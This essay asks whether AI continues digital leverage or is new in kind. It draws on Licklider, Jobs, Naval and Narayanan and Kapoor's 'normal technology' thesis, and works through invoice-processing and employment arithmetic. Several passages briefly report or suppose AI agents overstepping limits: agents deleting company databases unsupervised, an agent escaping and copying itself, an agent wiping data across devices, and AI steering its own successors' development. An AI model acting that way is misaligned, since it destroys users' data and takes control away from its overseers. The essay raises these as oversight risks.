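# Is AI an extension of digital leverage or a new kind of technology, and what follows for human oversight?

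## What digital leverage is and what is being asked about AI

Digital leverage is the use of software and networks to multiply one person's work at almost no extra cost. A programmer who writes a tax calculator once can serve ten people or ten million with it, and the program runs unattended. Since about 1960, people have described computers in roughly this way, as machines that extend what a person can do. Artificial intelligence (AI) now writes, codes and carries out long tasks with little instruction, and people disagree about whether that description still fits. Some see AI as the latest and strongest form of leverage. Others think it differs in kind from earlier technology, so that experience with software or electricity is a poor guide to it. The answer matters for human oversight, meaning the arrangements that let people understand, correct, stop and take responsibility for what an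 AI system does.

### Leverage and its digital form

Leverage is the ratio of output to the hours a person spends directing the work. Deseret News' *It's Leverage, Not Magic* (2025), an opinion piece about consulting firms, uses the word in nearly the same sense, to mean more value for each unit of effort. A manager who hands a task to a junior colleague gains leverage, and so does the junior colleague who hands part of it to an AI. The hours spent directing the work have to include time spent checking it. A young consultant in the piece would be terrified to bring his manager a recommendation that came only from AI, because an analyst must be able to defend every number.

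Digital leverage differs from other kinds in two ways. First, each extra copy or run costs little. If a program costs F to write and c to run once, n runs cost F + cn in total, or F/n + c each. For a hired clerk, c is a wage, and the average cost never falls below it. For software, c is close to zero, so the average cost can fall close to zero as n grows. Second, a program runs unattended, so output can grow without more hours of direction.

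### From symbiosis to the bicycle

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of his own working hours, which he admitted was a sample of one. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs, converting other people's measurements into comparable form. Drawing on this record, *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a division of labour in which people set the goals, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers do the routine work between decisions. Licklider thought the computers of his day were held back because a programmer had to foresee every alternative, and when something unforeseen came up the program stopped and waited for a person. He did not expect the partnership to last for ever, and thought it entirely possible that machines would in time outdo the brain at most of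 its work. He guessed that the interim would last fifteen years, but said it might be ten or five hundred.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart wanted to raise a person's ability to understand and solve complex problems. He imagined an architect drawing a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The clerk calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about the window. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person working with tools, language and methods, and the machine was only one part of it.

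The popular image of digital leverage, the computer as a bicycle for the mind, comes from Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple. He was already using it in a 1980 presentation, according to *Steve Jobs in 1980 on PCs as ‘bicycles for the mind’* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2011). Jobs liked to recall a magazine chart of how efficiently animals move, on which the condor came first until somebody tested a human on a bicycle. In *A {Racing} Bicycle for the Mind* (2022), Dan Reed, a supercomputing researcher who blogs as hpcdan, looked again at the chart, which appeared in *Scientific American* in March 1973 and did not include a condor. Jobs had the main point right, though, since a cyclist uses about a fifth of the energy of a walker. In a later interview with the broadcaster WGBH, Jobs described people as tool builders whose tools amplify abilities they already have.

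The investor Naval Ravikant uses the idea of leverage to explain wealth. *Product and Media are New Leverage* (Naval, 2019) contrasts code and media with the older forms of leverage, labour and capital. An employer needs people who agree to follow, and a business needs people who agree to invest, but nobody needs permission to write a program or record a podcast. Ravikant describes the programmer as commanding an "army of robots" in data centres that works through the night. He adds that these robots are not very smart and need very precise instructions.

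AI has loosened that last condition. Seven years on, *A Motorcycle for the Mind* (Naval and Nivi, 2026) still treats AI as leverage, and Ravikant estimates that a fleet of AIs makes a programmer perhaps five to ten times as productive as before. But he also calls the change "a big leap", because people can now give instructions in plain English. Other writers prefer different vehicles. Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books, chooses a jet plane in *Jet Planes for the Mind* (O'Reilly, 2025). The software engineer Greg Wilson, quoted in Watters's *Derailleur of the Mind*, likens language models to e-bikes, which take people up hills they could not climb before but endanger pedestrians. RealClearBooks' *Why AI Is a Train, Not a Bicycle* (2026) compares AI to a train. A cyclist steers the whole way, while a train passenger only chooses a destination. A routine office task shows more clearly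 than a vehicle how much control the person keeps.

### Paying the invoices

For example, a company might employ a clerk to process its suppliers' invoices by hand. The clerk compares each invoice with the order and delivery note, checks the price and decides whether to pay, getting through 40 a day (an invented but plausible figure). A person makes every decision, including difficult ones, such as when a supplier's bank details have changed or a delivery arrived a crate short.

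A spreadsheet adds up what a company owes and sorts the bills by due date. A clerk who uses it works faster but still decides on each payment, and someone has to judge whether the formulas are right.

A script is a short program that follows fixed rules. For example, a programmer might write a script that pays an invoice on its due date if the supplier is on the approved list and the amount is within 2% of the order, and otherwise sets the invoice aside. The script can process 40,000 invoices overnight. People decide the rule once, then review only the invoices that the script sets aside.

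The script followed a rule, but an AI agent is given a goal, such as paying what the company owes on time and querying anything that looks wrong. It reads invoices in any layout, searches old emails for a missing order number, writes to the supplier, works out whether the contract allows a fuel surcharge, and pays. The company still decides the goal, which accounts the agent may touch, how large a payment it may make alone, and whether the month's results are acceptable. The clerk used to settle awkward cases, and the script left them for a person. The agent now settles them itself unless someone has told it to ask.

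Leverage multiplies mistakes along with everything else. At an error rate of 1%, a clerk who processes 40 invoices a day makes 0.4 errors a day, or two in a working week, while a system that processes 40,000 makes 400 errors a day. To match the clerk's daily total, the system's error rate would have to fall to one in 100,000. A thousand clerks would also make 400 errors a day between them, but they would make different mistakes, and each would be looking at the invoice at the time. One faulty rule, or one misreading by an agent that runs in many copies, can produce the same mistake hundreds of times with nobody watching. Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* lists the automation of flawed decisions at scale among the more immediate risks of AI.

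Checking every invoice would catch many of these errors, but people would again have to spend many hours on the work. If one check takes a minute, 40,000 checks take about 667 hours, a full day's work for 83 people. If directing the work takes d hours and checking each invoice takes v hours, the leverage for n invoices is n/(d + vn), which can never exceed 1/v however fast the machine is. With one-minute checks, the limit is 60 invoices per human hour. A company that wants more must check a sample, check only the risky invoices, or find a quicker way to check. Something similar has happened in programming, where Willison (2026) reports in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* that with coding agents the bottleneck has moved to testing.

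### Models, agents and general-purpose technologies

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. In ordinary programming, a person specifies every step. Naval and Nivi explain that to make a model, engineers instead feed very large datasets into an adjustable structure, and training searches within that structure for a program that can produce more data of the same sort. A language model is a model trained on text. Companies build products on models. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the example of an AI code editor built on a language model, and warns that tests of the model do not show whether the product is useful.

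An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, choosing and taking actions itself. It is typically a model running in a loop with tools. Software passes the goal to the model, which proposes an action, such as opening a file. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. The loop ends when the model outputs a signal that the task is finished or when the loop reaches a limit.

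Agents improved quickly during 2026. In February, the second International AI Safety Report found that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2026, *AI Safety*). By December, the strongest agents, working alone or in large teams, often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since finishing a task often is a weaker achievement than finishing it reliably. Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their coauthors want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). An agent with a good average score on invoices might still treat the same invoice differently on different days.

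A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is used across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this kind of technology with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it. Afterwards, output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than before. A general-purpose technology has a longer-lived effect because each round of inventions leads to others. The OECD working paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* finds that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, appears to have all the defining features. This finding does not settle the question of oversight, because AI, unlike electricity, can choose its next action.

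### What AI is, what it will become and how to treat it

Disputes about whether AI is "just" more leverage often mix a description, a forecast and a recommendation. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out the normal technology view, which holds that AI is a tool that people can keep control of and that will spread over decades. The essay presents this view as all three kinds of claim but distinguishes between them, so a reader can accept one and doubt another.

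Much of the argument about what AI is now concerns whether to call it a tool or a worker. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said in 2025 that earlier software was a set of tools, whereas AI is a worker that uses tools. O'Reilly replies that, by this test, the Amazon website has been a worker for years, since it searches a catalogue, calls one program to work out the tax and another to take the payment, and sends instructions to warehouse robots and drivers. Yet he grants that Amazon's software follows predetermined paths and that AI can handle more novel situations. That difference probably matters more than the label, because it also separates the script from the agent in the invoice office.

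The camps disagree more about what AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid change. Both sides accept that AI is, broadly speaking, a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people do just as well, but faster and cheaper. They also agree that things would not be normal at all if anyone built and deployed such systems within a decade, but they disagree about whether that will happen. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* traces its side's biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, with less and less human work.

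The record of such forecasts should lower everyone's confidence. In *Import AI 463*, Clark (2026) relays the law scholar Matthew Tokson's argument that people are bad at anticipating how technologies will be built and used. A technology's capabilities may be easier to predict than its social effects. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the 2021 predictions of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, were eerily accurate about the technology itself but mostly got the direction of its social effects wrong.

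How people should treat AI is partly a choice. O'Reilly expects a company that thinks of AI as a worker to automate what it already does, and a company that thinks of it as a tool to push its staff towards new and harder problems. Whether AI will turn out to be normal still matters to this choice, though perhaps less than people assume. Thompson (2026) argues in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that the most urgent policy disputes are fundamentally disagreements about whether AI is normal. For some policies that seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor think that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, and someone with the opposite forecast could hardly agree. But in the joint essay in Asterisk, both camps agree, despite their opposed forecasts, that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems.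 They also agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning that it may act against its builders' values and expectations.

### Three senses of "new in kind"

A technology can be new in how it works, in its economic effects or in the control it needs, and it can be new in some of these ways but not others. A shipping container is just a steel box, with nothing new in how it works, but it transformed world trade. A nuclear power station works unlike any earlier plant and needs international inspectors, but it supplies the same electricity over the same wires.

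There is a good case that AI is new in how it works. Training produces the program, people give instructions in ordinary language, and the system can continue where a script would have stopped. The other two claims need separate evidence. An earlier OECD paper, *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth* (2024), treats AI as a potential general-purpose technology, which is a familiar economic type, but also credits it with a unique capacity for autonomy and self-improvement. These views are compatible. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise say in *AI as Normal Technology* that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a person can consistently accept that AI will spread slowly and doubt that it will be easy to control.

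Arguments that jump from one sense to another therefore deserve some suspicion. Microsoft reasons that AI extends structures already present in human thought and language, so responsibility for its behaviour stays with the people who build it and cannot pass to the model. That conclusion may well be right, but it does not depend on the premise, because the law could hold builders responsible for a system that did not resemble human thought at all. Similarly, AI could have little economic effect and still need human control. If only one company in twenty let an AI agent pay its invoices, national productivity figures would barely move, but each of those companies would still need someone with the authority to stop a payment to a fraudster immediately.

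## The case that AI continues earlier technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the fullest case that experience with earlier technology still applies to AI. They compare its likely effects to those of the industrial revolution, and they expect its abilities to keep improving. What they expect to be slow is the passage from a better model to a changed economy. As they set it out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay of April 2025, and have refined it since, the argument has four steps:

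1. AI reaches the economy through methods, products, early adoption and adaptation, and each of these moves at its own speed.
2. The large effects come with adaptation, which is the slowest and takes decades.
3. People therefore have time to adjust and many chances to intervene, so they can stay in control.
4. As AI does more of the tasks, more of people's work becomes directing and checking AI.

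Each step has drawn objections, and some of these are much more serious than others.

### From a better model to a changed workplace

Narayanan pointed out in his 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that people do not use electricity directly. They use appliances, which somebody had to invent. Coding agents play the same role for language models. The table compares the two technologies.

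| Stage | Electricity in factories | AI in software |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Electromagnetism, alternating and direct current | Language models |
| Products | Motors and appliances | Coding agents |
| Early adoption | Owners put an electric motor where the steam engine stood | Programmers try agents with little supervision, then learn to supervise them |
| Adaptation | Owners rebuild the factory around the production line | Unknown; perhaps each team has software made for it alone |

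Much of the delay between a method and a useful product arises because reliability lags behind accuracy. An agent that is 70% accurate might succeed every time on the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can give it those tasks and no others. Or it might fail 30% of the time on any task, without warning, which makes it nearly useless for unattended work. Narayanan's team at Princeton found that the usual tests of agents do not distinguish between these cases. The team also found that reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points, while accuracy rose sharply, across models that three leading companies released over about two years.

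Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where mistakes have serious consequences, and running without supervision. The script in the invoice office has the last two but is not general-purpose. An agent that reads any invoice and pays large sums needs a person to supervise it.

Where mistakes can do serious harm, old methods can persist for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. There was good reason for caution. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals in its training data was whether a doctor had already prescribed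 antibiotics for sepsis, which hospitals don't yet know when they need the prediction.

### Forty years of electric factories

The historical evidence for slow adaptation comes mainly from factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, and gears and belts carried its power to the machines, which had to stand where the belts could reach them. When electricity came, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but changed nothing else, and they gained little. The gains came once owners understood that electric power could go wherever they needed it, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. They also had to change how they trained, hired and managed people. The economic historian Paul David, whom Narayanan and Kapoor follow here, found that electricity barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central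 power station.

Narayanan thinks that describing AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for workers repeats the factory owners' mistake. In the invoice office, a company that replaces the clerk with an agent but keeps the old chain of approvals still has to wait for a manager to sign on Thursday. A company that reorganised might stop using supplier invoices altogether, since it already knows what it ordered and what arrived. But it would have to renegotiate with every supplier, satisfy its auditors and find other work for the manager.

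Software needs no new factories, which is an obvious objection to this comparison. Factory owners had to scrap working equipment and wait for power stations, whereas a company can give all its staff an agent in an afternoon, on computers it already has. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that buildings were only part of the delay. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, because institutions and the need for coordination hold back change.

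That answer supports a delay, but not one of 40 years, because some of those years were spent on construction and wiring, and nobody knows how many. If adaptation took ten years instead, the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's account could still be right, but legislators and schools would have far less time than the comparison with electricity suggests. New firms might also avoid the slow process of adaptation. Some investors now buy dental and accounting practices to rebuild them around AI, though Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this may turn out to be hype.

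### Has AI spread faster?

By August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market chatbot, 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept these figures but count hours instead of users. Most of the 40% used AI so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These estimates imply that people saved a quarter of their time in the hours when they used it. A personal computer was also expensive, so a household that bought one in the 1980s had made a larger commitment than someone who opens a free website.

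They are also unimpressed by the famous chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A year later it had apparently reached only 200 million, so growth had slowed sharply. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day.

But these numbers are from 2024 and 2025, and programmers have since adopted AI much faster. Narayanan writes in an undated note that, within about a year, many companies and teams have gone from expecting AI to write nearly all their code to having it do so. Factories adopted electric motors far more slowly. It seems that early adoption can be quick when the product is good and the users are keen. The argument then depends mainly on adaptation, which in Narayanan's view had not really started by July 2026, even in software.

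Narayanan and Kapoor used to attribute the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast to a cognitive bias, but they now think the feeling has a real cause. People adopted dial-up internet gradually, as prices fell and websites multiplied, so they learned as they went. A new AI feature reaches everyone on the same day, and everyone has to decide at once whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this speeds up diffusion only slightly. Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, makes a similar argument from the sociology of technology. A few enthusiasts show what is possible, and others wait until a tool is obviously useful and easy to explain. He finds the pattern with AI so ordinary that it is "boring even". His remarks, addressed to a conference of historians, draw on decades of research into how people took up earlier tools, but he offers no new measurements for AI.

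A better objection is that AI could help organisations adapt to it faster. An AI agent can draft the new procedures, write the code that connects it to a 20-year-old accounting system, and answer the staff's questions about both, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the tightest limits lie outside the technology. A new medicine needs clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of patients, and more computing power cannot shorten a patient's illness. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also not written down.

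In July Narayanan named four barriers (reliability, integration with existing systems, unwritten knowledge and regulation) and said that no laboratory would solve them. This is convincing for regulation and for unwritten knowledge, such as a clerk's knowledge of which supplier always ships a crate short. It is much less convincing for reliability and integration, because those are largely engineering problems that AI companies are working on, and Narayanan hopes that reliability will keep improving.

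### Does slow change keep people in control?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow effects to human control also assumes that AI does good or harm when someone deploys it, not when someone develops it. If so, every deployment gives a company, a regulator or a court a chance to set terms. They favor audits, monitoring, narrow permissions, and automatic cut-offs like those stock exchanges adopted after the Flash Crash of 2010, rather than requiring a person to approve every action. That requirement would remove most of the leverage, as with the 40,000 invoices, and in most settings, they argue, the person would end up approving actions without checking them or the company would lose to a less careful rival.

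However, slow adoption on average does not slow the fastest adopter. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this and discuss an agent that controls almost every consumer device and wipes out data everywhere, which they treat as a reason to prevent such concentrations of power. They also consider an obscure company whose agent escapes and copies itself, which they classify as a misalignment problem. They exclude military AI from their analysis because so much of it is secret and its dynamics are different.

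The premise looks weakest inside AI companies. A company that trains a model can use it in its own research the same day, without having to persuade customers or rebuild an old factory. Development and deployment then happen almost together, and most of the external constraints in the argument do not apply.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

If people keep control, Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory workers came to monitor assembly lines. Software engineers have gone furthest in this direction. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes engineers' work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build by working out what users need and specifying it precisely. They execute by designing and writing the code. They deliver by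 testing the result, fitting it into other systems, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. All of this depends on a deep understanding of the code and the business. AI has shrunk the work of execution but left deciding and delivering roughly as they were.

If execution takes up a share s of an engineer's time and AI makes it k times faster, the same work takes (1 − s) + s/k of the original time. Narayanan puts s at perhaps a third. An eightfold speed-up would then let an engineer produce about 1.4 times as much, and even if execution took no time at all, the limit would be 1.5 times. That limit is sensitive to s, and estimates of how much time developers spend on coding range from 9% to 61%, according to a 2019 paper that also surveyed about 6,000 developers at Microsoft. The limit is about 1.1 times at 9% and about 2.6 times at 61%.

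The best evidence for the sandwich fits these figures fairly well. In a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30% more releases. Lines of code are a poor measure of work and releases vary in size, so the close match is probably partly luck. Still, if writing code had been the main constraint, releases should have risen much more. The same researchers found no increase in how much people used the resulting mobile apps.

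The arithmetic can also be used against the thesis. If AI made execution instant and also halved the time that deciding and delivering take, output would triple. The thesis therefore depends on whether deciding and delivering resist automation, and Narayanan and Kapoor give two quite different reasons to think they do.

One argument that AI continues earlier technology is that each decision it takes over leaves a harder one for people. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can have it made cheaply, so companies distinguish themselves by the harder decision above it. Proponents see an early version of this view in *No Silver Bullet*, an essay that the computer scientist Fred Brooks wrote 40 years ago. Brooks separated the accidental difficulty of software, such as clumsy programming languages, from the essential difficulty of specifying what a program should do, and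 argued that better tools remove only the accidental kind. But even if there is always a harder decision, people will be given it only as long as they make it better than AI does. Brooks could take for granted that they would, but the two camps now disagree about this.

The other reason concerns accountability. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if AI became technically able to deliver software on its own, societies could choose to keep a person answerable for it through law and professional norms. This seems right, but delivering software also includes checking it. The law can require an engineer's signature however capable AI becomes, but it is much harder to require that she understand what she is signing. If she stops checking, she provides little oversight even though she remains accountable.

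Checking agents' work is already hard. Simon Willison, a well-known developer, has said that supervising agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning. Some people who took up software development because agents are cheap skip the checking entirely. In logged sessions volunteered by open-source developers, code that nobody had supervised or reviewed introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code that people wrote alone.

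Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will keep paying people to supervise AI, though critics disagree. They compare reports of unsupervised agents deleting company databases to "man bites dog" stories, which make the news because they are rare. This is one of their weaker arguments, because people notice a deleted database but usually don't notice when an engineer approves code without reading it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that nobody has good data on how often people use AI for high-stakes work without proper supervision, and call this one of the most critical gaps in the evidence.

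### Software jobs and three rounds of layoffs

The sandwich implies that AI should not put large numbers of software engineers out of work, but layoffs at three companies in 2026 appeared to refute this. In February the payments company Block said it would cut 4,000 jobs, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI allowed smaller teams. Snap cut about 1,000 in April, and its chief executive noted that AI was generating 65% of new code. In May Intuit, which makes accounting software, cut 3,000 while announcing deals with Anthropic and OpenAI.

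Narayanan and Kapoor found other explanations for the job cuts at all three companies. Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was short of money. A data scientist there who turned down a large raise and quit reported very limited gains from AI. Snap was under pressure from an activist investor, and many of its cuts were in one augmented-reality division, whereas cuts driven by AI would have affected programmers across the company. Intuit's chief executive denied that AI played any part in its cuts and said the company had too many layers of management.

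They found the same pattern in every such story they examined, and surveys suggest it is common. In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better than a lack of money. In another, 21% of executives said they had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2% said they had made them because of AI they had already put to use. New York State has asked companies since March 2025 to tick a box if automation contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers affected in the state. Companies may well under-report, since ticking the box brings them no benefit and some risk.

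All this shows that executives blame AI too readily, but it shows less about whether AI reduces employment. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, companies that need fewer people mostly just hire fewer. In a more telling study, Federal Reserve economists found that US software jobs were still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than they would have without AI. Three years at that rate would leave roughly 9% fewer jobs than otherwise. The economists could not count the self-employed, so some of the missing engineers may have started businesses.

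Whether software employment eventually rises or falls depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. Suppose each engineer produces *a* times as much, prices fall in proportion, and demand has elasticity ε, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises sales by about ε%. Employment then changes by a factor of *a*^(ε−1). If *a* = 1.3, employment grows by 30% when ε = 2 and shrinks by about 12% when ε = 0.5. Farm employment shrank because people can only eat so much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect software employment to grow, as it has since 1950, and that seems more likely than not in the near term.

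Evidence from other occupations is weaker than it looks. In July, Narayanan offered translators as a striking example of stable employment, a decade after AI translation came close to human quality. Yet the April 2025 essay had listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. Either one of these statements is wrong or the answer depends heavily on which figures one uses.

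Even if totals hold steady, there could also be a problem for oversight. One reader commented under the June essay that demand for junior engineers was falling dramatically, and that juniors learn the trade in the execution layer, which AI is taking over. If so, in five years there may be too few people who can decide and deliver. Narayanan and Kapoor had left the question of what happens to individual engineers for a later essay.

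### If AI begins to improve itself

Narayanan told his audience in July 2026 that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity intervenes, such as recursive self-improvement. *AI as Normal Technology* had already said in a September 2025 footnote that the thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrived. The authors thought then that researchers were nowhere close to it, but by the following July Narayanan was asking what would follow if a company achieved it within a year.

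He answered that much less would follow than people think. He separates self-improvement from three other things: AI with a humanlike range of abilities, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none of these implies any of the others. "Self-improvement" is also vague. It could mean a model that suggests thousands of small adjustments to its own design and keeps the ones that work, which he regards as an old technique with a grander name, or it could mean replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He expects progress to come first on things that are easy to check, such as speed and efficiency. That expectation is at least consistent with a November estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Dean Ball of OpenAI reports the estimate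 in *Iron Makes Iron*.

In his note, Narayanan is more worried about control. He argues that people will keep the essential but hard-to-formalise work that falls between tasks, and that this human bottleneck is good because it gives people places to intervene. "Full" self-improvement, in which AI runs the whole loop, could remove those places. Ball finds much of the current alarm about self-improvement extreme, but he agrees that letting AI control the development of its successors would be a bad idea. The loop may also be too weak for runaway improvement. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, though he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

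With this exception, it is unclear whether the thesis still predicts anything. Its proponents have called it a very weak claim, and in 2025 they said that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. That is consistent, since they think the delay occurs after models are developed, but evidence for or against the thesis then has to come from outside the laboratory.

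The view that AI continues earlier technology leads to several predictions that events could contradict. Making the execution layer instant and perfect should change software employment only slightly. High-stakes fields should go on adopting AI slowly. In more and more occupations, people with purely technical skills should lose ground to people who also decide and deliver, just as American labour statistics show programmers losing ground to software engineers for over 20 years. The April 2025 essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI took a clear and lasting lead over such teams in forecasting tournaments, that would count against the view. So would a healthy company that safely shipped critical software for years with hardly anyone who understood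 it. The claim that adaptation takes decades is the hardest to test, because nobody can check it until much of that time has passed.

### Print, markets and large models

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, give people a new way to use information that others have accumulated. They object to treating the models mainly as intelligent agents. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, losing most of the detail, and a large model does something similar with an enormous body of text and images.

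This claim is about what models are, while Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about how models' effects reach society. Someone could believe that a language model is a kind of interactive library and still expect it to upend publishing within five years. The two views also draw attention to different problems. If a model condenses a culture, it matters whose writing went into it, who gets paid, and whether everyone who consults it starts to think alike. Narayanan shares the last worry, and suspects that researchers who rely on the same few models will produce more papers and fewer new ideas. Nobody can find that kind of harm by checking outputs one at a time, because each paper may be good.

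The view that AI continues earlier technologies, such as markets, fits a model that answers questions better than it fits an agent. An agent that handles invoices may draw on everything people have written about accounting, but it also pays suppliers. Even if AI does belong with these technologies, that doesn't make it easy to control. Nobody decides what a market does, and societies have gone through crashes during the centuries they have spent learning to regulate markets.

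### Objections to the word "normal"

Some critics object mainly to the word "normal". The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that automation as broad as Narayanan expects would be highly abnormal. He and Kapoor have more or less conceded the point about the word. They never meant "normal" to mean "mundane", and they have written that in an ideal world their title would have been simply "AI as Technology".

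Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, accepts in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk she gave in November, that the phrase "normal technology" was meant to counter predictions of doom. But she argues that it also implies that technology always moves in one direction, which people call progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, whose study of automation in post-war American industry found that scientists and engineers served the interests of owners and government agencies while presenting themselves as neutral. Watters thinks that people have a choice, although those who predict doom and those who predict abundance both tell them they have none.

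This objection is partly unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, as Watters allows it may be. They reject technological determinism outright. Narayanan told the Seoul conference that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI were perfectly aligned, and that people should fight it politically. But the objection is partly right, because the last of their four stages is adaptation, and they include no stage at which people try the technology and give it up. They have also written that they "definitely agree with AI boosters" that AI is not going away. A school board that assumes AI will remain will ask how teachers should supervise an AI tutor, but may never consider whether to have one.

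Vinsel's account of adoption leaves more room for refusal, since people who buy something useless put it in a closet and forget about it. People who choose their own tools can refuse them this way. When an employer imposes a tool, Vinsel counts the manager as the adopter, and the staff who have to work with it may have no say.

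## Economic models in which AI amplifies human judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over execution and leave decisions to people. If they are right, good decisions should become more valuable as they get cheaper to carry out, though some decision-makers may gain more than others. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) turn Jobs's metaphor into a mathematical model to work out who gains most. They treat both computers and AI as cognitive tools, and ask which human abilities such tools replace and which they make more valuable.

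### One skill and two kinds of judgement

Implementation skill is how much of a task a person gets done with a given effort. In the invoice office, a clerk with more of this skill gets through 60 invoices a day instead of 40. Opportunity judgement is the ability to see what could be improved. A clerk who has it notices that half of all queries come from one supplier's confusing form. Payoff judgement is the ability to know what an outcome is worth, and therefore what to do. A clerk with good payoff judgement knows that late payment could ruin a small supplier, and that preventing this is worth losing a discount elsewhere.

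AI does prediction well, but prediction is different from all of these. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), an article in the IMF's magazine, explains that prediction assigns probabilities to outcomes, while judgement assigns values to them. For example, an AI system might estimate a 3% chance that an invoice is fraudulent. The decision to hold the payment also depends on how much worse it is to pay a fraudulent invoice than to delay paying an honest supplier.

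### Two workers with the same tool

Suppose each improvement is worth $100, and two workers spot 80% and 40% of the chances to make one. If each has time to deal with two chances a week, they produce $160 and $80 a week on average. A tool that lets them deal with ten raises these figures to $800 and $400. The tool has no judgement of its own. It multiplies both workers' output by five, so the gap between them grows from $80 to $400. The ratio is still two to one, so whether inequality has increased depends on how one measures it.

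Now suppose the AI also points out opportunities, which raises the weaker worker's rate to 70% and leaves the stronger worker's at 80%. The weaker worker then produces $700, and the gap falls from $400 to $100. The dollar gap therefore widens when a tool only adds speed, but narrows when it also supplies judgement to those who lack it.

Judgement matters even more in the model itself than in this example, because a worker has to find one improvement after another and stops the first time she fails. She finds the next improvement with probability γ, and each one brings a net gain of M. After each success she faces the same odds again, so her expected total gain is V = γ(M + V), which gives V = γM/(1 − γ). This is 4M at γ = 0.8 and about 0.67M at γ = 0.4, so a worker who is twice as likely to find the next improvement is expected to produce six times as much. That seems about right for designing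 a product, where each version leads to ideas for the next, but too strong for paying invoices, where new work arrives whether or not the clerk finds improvements.

The gain from each improvement depends on the tool:

M = p(se; θ)αΔ − c(e; θ)

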